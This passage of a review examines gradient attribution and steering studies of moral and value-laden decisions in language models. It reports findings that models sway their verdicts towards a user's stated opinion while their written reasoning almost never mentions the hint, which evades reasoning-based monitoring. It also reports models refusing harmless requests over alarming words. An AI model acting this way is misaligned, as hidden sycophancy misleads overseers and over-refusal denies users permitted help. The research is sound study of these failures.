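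If many of the highest-scoring words in 100 moral prompts are words like "dying" and "stealing", that is similarly weak evidence that the model focuses on moral words. A fairer test would choose the words on 50 of the prompts, measure their scores on the other 50, and repeat the procedure with prompts about etiquette. A researcher who tries several baselines and keeps the one whose heatmaps look most moral is also selecting, and so needs to test that baseline on separate prompts.

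### Other reports of moral neurons and features

Several studies have reported moral components using weaker or different controls. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, used 284 pairs such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". In two late layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, they picked the neurons whose activation differed most between the two versions, then raised or lowered those activations at the last token. They reported a "flip" on every pair when they changed five neurons per layer.

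A flip seems to mean a shift in the log-odds of more than about 0.04, since the model already favoured the permissive answer on 253 of the 284 pairs. Liga and Yu also tested beforehand which direction of push on each neuron made the answer more permissive, so some shift was likely. They left a comparison with random directions to later work and chose the strength of the push using the same pairs on which they reported results.

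Their intervention did not change the text the model generated for neutral control prompts, on topics such as the weather and the capital of France. This suggests that it doesn't affect answers about unrelated facts, but the controls can't show whether the neurons are specific to moral judgment or affect every verdict on conduct. The later study suggests that they affect other verdicts too. In the late layers of all 14 models, the average changes in neurons' activity between better and worse versions were similar for moral and other normative pairs, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.94.

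Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed a direction from the average difference between short scenarios that violate it and scenarios that only break a social convention. The scenarios had similar lengths, and the moral ones were not consistently more negative in tone, so the directions are less likely to reflect only length or negativity.

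The directions also separated moral Reddit posts from comparison posts, though with a lot of overlap. In the base model with the clearest separation, a moral post scored higher than a comparison post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Yu and colleagues then added the directions to the models' hidden states while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. They also tried the ten SAE features closest to each direction, and in 17 of 20 cases these had at least as strong an effect as the direction. Because the features were chosen for their closeness to the direction, their combined direction probably resembled it, so this result is not fully independent evidence that the features are moral.

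These findings are compatible with the model using the same mechanism for all verdicts. A moral direction could have a large effect when a researcher adds a lot of it and still contribute only a few per cent to an ordinary verdict. The cue word "morally" is also a less likely explanation here, because scenarios could count as moral without ending in it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained classifiers to distinguish sentences about six moral foundations from matched neutral sentences. The classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. This suggests that the moral foundations share something the other concepts lack, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared factor could be emotional salience. It could also be the general evaluation that the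 located heads carry, which the neutral sentences don't control for.

*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) reports that 23 models fail to represent the distinction between opposed moral categories. This seems to conflict with the other results, since the models in those studies have directions that separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, or one moral foundation from another. One possible explanation is that two hidden states can be very similar overall and still differ along a single direction that decides the verdict.

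Li and colleagues also isolated moral features in Qwen3-8B and adjusted how they relate to one another. The adjusted model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial benchmark. According to Liga, Yu and Magnini, Li and colleagues identified the features by their correlation with moral dimensions of a labelled dataset. Such a correlation cannot show whether a feature represents morality or social norms in general, even if changing the feature improves the model's answers.

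Automatic labels are even weaker evidence. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that only about 5% of the neurons their tool listed for 54 moral prompts had ethics-related labels. Some of the most active neurons had labels that matched the setting, such as levers in trolley problems. They did not intervene on the neurons, and they note that a high rank is not evidence that a neuron affects the verdict. They also caution against concluding from the small percentage that ethics plays a small role.

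Of these studies of moral components, only Yu and colleagues' study used another kind of norm as its control, and it measured how its directions affected moral, personal and political values. Adding its care direction to prompts about tents and dinner parties would show whether the direction changes moral verdicts in particular. Liga, Yu and Magnini tried something similar with the average difference between their moral and normative phrases. Adding this difference made the models more likely to call a matter moral, but it lowered the scores of every kind of phrase.

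## What have gradient attributions shown about value-laden decisions?

Few studies apply gradients to a value-laden decision, and fewer check the scores by intervening inside the model. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough example. It examines how a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning about everyday moral conflicts, even when the reasoning never mentions that opinion.

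The conflicts came from Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with labels based on an online community's judgments. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, answered whether each anecdote's author was in the wrong. Each anecdote appeared once on its own and once with a hint from the user: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

Without the hint, Gemma's answers matched the community's label 76.2% of the time and DeepSeek's 72.3%. With the hint, Gemma's rate fell to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 62.5%. These falls probably understate how many answers changed. The hint was always that the author was to blame, so it pushed the models towards the community's label whenever the community blamed the author too.

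Im and colleagues then did a keyword search of 500 responses from each model for any acknowledgment of the hint. They found it in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's. The search may have missed some, but someone who monitored only the written reasoning would usually have seen no sign of the hint.

### Scoring edits instead of words

Two sampled responses can differ for many reasons besides the hint. To isolate its effect, Im and colleagues took a response that the model had already written and ran the same text through the model after each prompt. At every position they compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

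$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

They then trained a small network to imitate the effect of adding or removing the hint. At a layer near the middle of the model, it adds a vector $z_j$ to the residual stream at each position $j$ to make the probabilities from a run without the hint match those from a run with it, or the reverse. For DeepSeek, these edits removed 47.8% of the average divergence between the two runs' probabilities. Training the network to reproduce the other run's hidden states instead removed only 20.4%, and for Gemma it could increase the divergence. Making two runs' hidden states more alike therefore doesn't guarantee that their probabilities will be more alike.

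Integrated gradients (IG) scored these edits rather than the words of the prompt. By completeness, the scores add up to the edits' total reduction in the divergence. The baseline is a run with no edits, so the path starts from the model's ordinary state on a natural prompt and avoids the problem of blank embeddings. A positive score means that the edit moved the output closer to the model's output after the other prompt. It does not mean that the edit favoured blaming the author, because the divergence covers every token of the response and the verdict is only a small part of it.

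To test the scores, Im and colleagues removed one edit at a time and reran the rest of the model. In each response they tried the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, then calculated the rank correlation between score and effect. The table gives the medians, with two alternatives to IG for comparison:

| Predictor of an edit's effect | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| IG score | 0.58 | 0.68 |
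| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP score | 0.18 | 0.16 |

IG did better than looking for large edits. RelP did poorly, although it had tracked exact patching well in several other models, possibly because it took its gradient only at the point with no edits, while IG averaged gradients over 16 points along the path.

The sampling probably inflates IG's correlations, since half of the tested edits were the ones with the most extreme scores. When Im and colleagues tested every edit in ten responses per model, the correlations were lower. They suspect that noise dominates among the many edits with scores near zero. The scores therefore seem better suited to finding a few influential positions than to ranking all of them.

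### Indents, blank lines and the question

Im and colleagues looked at the 5% of tokens with the largest absolute scores in each prompt and response. If the kind of token made no difference, this group would include about 5% of the occurrences of any token. For Gemma, it included 29.5% of four-space indents, 23.1% of blank lines and 29.5% of the occurrences of "wrong". For DeepSeek, it included 34.1% of the occurrences of "wrong", 28.0% of those of "user" and 22.8% of those of "author".

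Most of the frequent high-scoring tokens were either filler tokens or words from the question "Is the author in the wrong?" The evidence is weaker for ordinary punctuation. Full stops were also frequent high-scoring tokens, but mainly because they are so common. They were in the top group 5.2% of the time for Gemma and 5.3% for DeepSeek, which is about what chance would produce.

The response has the same indents and blank lines in both runs, so this differs from token noise, where adding invisible characters changes the answer. These whitespace positions matter because the residual stream there can carry information about earlier text, including the hint.

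The order of the prompt also helps explain the scores. The hint comes after the anecdote, and these models compute each state only from earlier text, so their states over the anecdote are identical with and without the hint. The question comes immediately after the hint and is one of the first places where the states can differ. This comparison therefore could not have detected whether the details of the anecdote influenced the verdict.

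The edits came from a separately trained network, so Im and colleagues also tested the positions in the original model, using activation patching between runs with and without the hint. Patching the filler tokens and the question together removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the patches, the reduction was roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as when they patched the same number of random tokens.

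The two models also differed as the scores had suggested. Filler tokens mattered more in Gemma, where patching them alone removed 11.4% of the divergence, while the question mattered more in DeepSeek, where patching it alone removed 11.3%. These positions therefore contribute causally to the divergence, but more than 80% of it remained. The percentages describe word probabilities throughout the response, so they don't mean that patching reversed a sixth or a fifth of the fall in accuracy.

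### What the reasoning hid and the scores left unnamed

In one anecdote, the author had complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. A single edit at an indent in Gemma's response, which imitated removing the hint, made Gemma more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" instead of their "service", and to describe the author as "unfairly" treated instead of "dismissed". In another example, patching the question and filler tokens made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology than that they were "suspicious".

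The wording shifted with the user's opinion, but someone reading either version would find an ordinary discussion of the case and no sign of the shift. Comparing the probabilities after the two prompts shows the shift without gradients. IG added a list of positions inside the model through which the influence might pass, and patching confirmed that some of it does.

But a position's score does not show which consideration the model's state there represents. The state at a blank line might represent a wish to agree with the user, a belief that the user has noticed a real fault in the author's conduct, or just a harsher tone. These would be different reasons for blaming the author, but all three could give the blank line the same score. Patching in states from a prompt where a stranger, rather than the user, blames the author might help separate them. Im and colleagues tested only one hint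 on one dataset, and they leave the content of these states to future work.

### Steering a model with the highest-scoring words

*GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies IG more directly to a preference, using it to explain the difference in log-probability between a preferred response and a dispreferred one. This extends the log-odds target of the medicine prompt from single words to whole responses.

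The study used token removal to check the direction of the scores, which most tests of attribution in language models don't check. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B favour the preferred answer more. Removing those with the most positive scores had the opposite effect. So the scores identified words that affected how much the models favoured that answer, and the signs were right for the most negative and most positive groups, though this does not show that they were right for every word.

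GrAInS then turns these words into a way of changing the model's behaviour:

1. In each of 50 example prompts, blank out the three tokens with the most positive scores and record how the hidden state at the last token changes at each layer. Do the same for the three most negative.
2. For each layer, find the main direction of change across the examples for each group, and subtract the negative group's direction from the positive group's.
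3. Add the result to the model's hidden states whenever it answers a new prompt, and rescale the states to their original length.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. Toxigen tests toxicity, FaithEval tests whether answers stay faithful to a given text, and MMLU tests general knowledge. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning. CAA steers the model using the difference between its activations on good and bad examples, without using attribution.

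| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| LoRA | 40.7 | 58.8 | 69.9 | 67.7 |
| CAA | 44.6 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| GrAInS | 47.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 69.2 |

GrAInS improved all three targeted behaviours with almost no loss of general knowledge, whereas CAA lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 18 points. On SPA-VL, a set of safety preferences about images, LLaVA 1.6 7B favoured the preferred response in 48.4% of pairs with GrAInS, up from 40.2% without it.

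These gains are only indirect evidence for the attribution scores. CAA achieved about four fifths of the improvement on TruthfulQA without any attribution, and the methods differ in more than how they choose words. Steering also uses a direction pooled from 50 prompts, which could be useful even if many individual scores were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues used only five points along the IG path for these models, so the scores may only roughly approximate the integral. They acknowledge that score quality can vary with the model and the baseline.

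None of these tasks requires a moral verdict. A steering vector could make a model more lenient on the medicine prompt, but that wouldn't show whether the model gave more weight to the child's need or less weight to the theft.

### A medical decision with a stated trade-off

A call about a patient's risk involves values as well as probabilities, because a missed illness and a false alarm do different kinds of harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient will develop diabetes, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a case and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Calling the risk low has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and calling it high costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. It is therefore better to call the risk high whenever

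$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to about 5% if a missed case is 20 times as bad, and rises to about 95% if a false alarm is 20 times as bad.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked for a one-word answer, HIGH or LOW. They made gradient maps of the log-odds of HIGH against LOW by multiplying each position's internal activation by its gradient. The published maps show one patient, at three layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

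When the prompt added that the two errors were equally costly, the scores at "148", the patient's glucose level, and at "diabetes" shifted from favouring HIGH towards favouring LOW. This shift may reflect a general move towards LOW, because the added sentence also lowered this model's log-odds of HIGH by a median of 1.125 across all the patients. The shift therefore does not establish that the model gave the glucose reading less weight. Liu and colleagues call the maps illustrative and did not test them by intervening.

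After the first layers, each score applies to a position, not strictly to the word there, because the activation at "148" can contain information from earlier in the prompt. The last layer's map is almost blank, as we would expect for any prompt, because the model predicts the answer from the final position alone.

Behavioural tests revealed much more about the trade-off. Liu and colleagues told the models that a missed case was worse than a false alarm and raised the stated ratio from 2 to 20, which should move answers towards HIGH. They then swapped the two errors, which should move answers towards LOW. They tested four models with three wordings of the instruction, and only 2 of the 12 combinations passed both tests. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed with the paraphrases. In most of the failures, the log-odds moved in the same direction whichever error was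 said to be worse.

Simple classifiers could still identify, from every model's activations, which error was supposed to be worse. The models had information about the trade-off but mostly failed to use it correctly. An attribution map of a single prompt could not have shown this failure, which appears only across prompts that differ in how bad each error is.

### Why did the model refuse?

A refusal also involves a trade-off between helping the user and preventing harm. Several studies have used gradients to find which words lead models to refuse harmless requests. In *EVOREFUSE* (2025), one such request to Llama 3.1 8B was for a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavor". The words "dangerous" and "explode" stood out for their high gradient scores. Across a larger set of prompts, scores were consistently high for words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud". *EVOREFUSE*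 concludes that the model relies on superficial cues instead of understanding the whole instruction.

This explanation is plausible, but high scores on alarming words don't establish it, because a model that considered the whole sentence might also be sensitive to "dangerous". Replacing the word with "daring" would show whether the refusal depends on it, and putting "dangerous" into many other harmless requests would show whether the word alone is enough to cause a refusal.

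*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compared the words that three methods highlighted with trigger words that annotators had marked. SHAP reached an accuracy of 0.82, IG 0.76 and feature ablation 0.71. This comparison tests plausibility, because a method scores well by choosing the words that people expect. Ablation removes parts of the input and measures the effect. Its lower score could mean that it is a poor method, or that some refusals depend on words that the annotators had not marked.

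*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) summed gradient-times-embedding scores over whole sentences to compare how much versions of Qwen 2.5 7B relied on a request's background and how much on the question itself. In one version, CS-Chain-4k, the scores shifted from the background to the question. Such totals can suggest which part of a prompt to test, but they don't identify the consideration the model took from it. Positive and negative scores within a sentence can also cancel, so a sentence with a total near zero may still have affected the decision.

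### Judges and reward models

Developers also train models to evaluate other models' answers, and gradients can score the words of an answer for their part in that evaluation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, had a judge model decide whether a response met a written criterion by answering "True" or "False". They took gradient times embedding for the judge's verdict and used the scores to divide the reward among the tokens of the response:

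$$r_t = r \cdot \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the whole response, $b_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how unevenly the reward is spread. Training with these rewards worked better than giving every token the same credit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 on a set of research questions, compared with 65.9 for the standard method and 67.0 for a stronger competing method.

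As with GrAInS, better performance is only indirect evidence that the scores are right. The formula also discards the scores' signs. If two tokens have scores of 1 and −1 and $\tau$ is 1, they receive 88% and 12% of the reward, so a token that counted against the verdict still earns a positive reward. This may work well for training, but it would be a misleading explanation of a moral judgment with considerations on both sides.

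Explanations of one reward model may not apply to another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' rankings of individual tokens, without using gradients. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

### Moral statements across cultures

*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, applied attribution directly to moral statements, though it used SHAP rather than a gradient method. It studied cross-cultural moral variation in four language models, using ethical values data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and introduced a tool called "SHAP Logprob" to score individual tokens.

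SHAP calculates its scores by altering the input, so they are closer to interventions than gradients are. But like other Shapley values, they need not match the effect of changing one word in the full text. If a country's name had a high score in a statement about divorce, that would suggest the name affected the model's answer, but it would not show whether the model had used knowledge of that country's moral views, a stereotype or a common phrase. The thesis discusses the limitations of using SHAP to interpret moral variation.

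### How people read the colours

Even a faithful heatmap can mislead if people don't read its colours as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with words shaded in different shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the reader.

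Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. With colour held constant, ratings still rose with word length up to about eight characters, and words with strong positive or negative sentiment seemed more important than neutral ones. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. Discounting tokens in this way would mislead a reader of Im and colleagues' results, where some of the most influential positions were indents and blank lines.

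Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with real IG scores and 60 new participants. Word length still affected the ratings, but sentiment no longer had a significant effect. The evidence that readers overrate emotional words is therefore weaker than the evidence about length. On the medicine prompt, people might read too much into "medicine" and too little into "for", even if both were highlighted in the same colour.

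Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret a word's saliency score. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a word in a phrase such as "New York" seemed more important if the word to its left had a stronger colour. If the neighbour was unrelated, its stronger colour made the word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but the pattern for left and right neighbours was different. A strong colour on "dying" might therefore change how important "child" looks, even though the score for "child" stays the same.

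Better displays can reduce some of these errors. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, word length no longer affected the ratings. Correcting the colours also reduced how much ratings drifted as participants worked through the sentences. Neither change was meant to stop readers judging a word by how important it would be to them, as the participant who discounted the full stop seems to have done.
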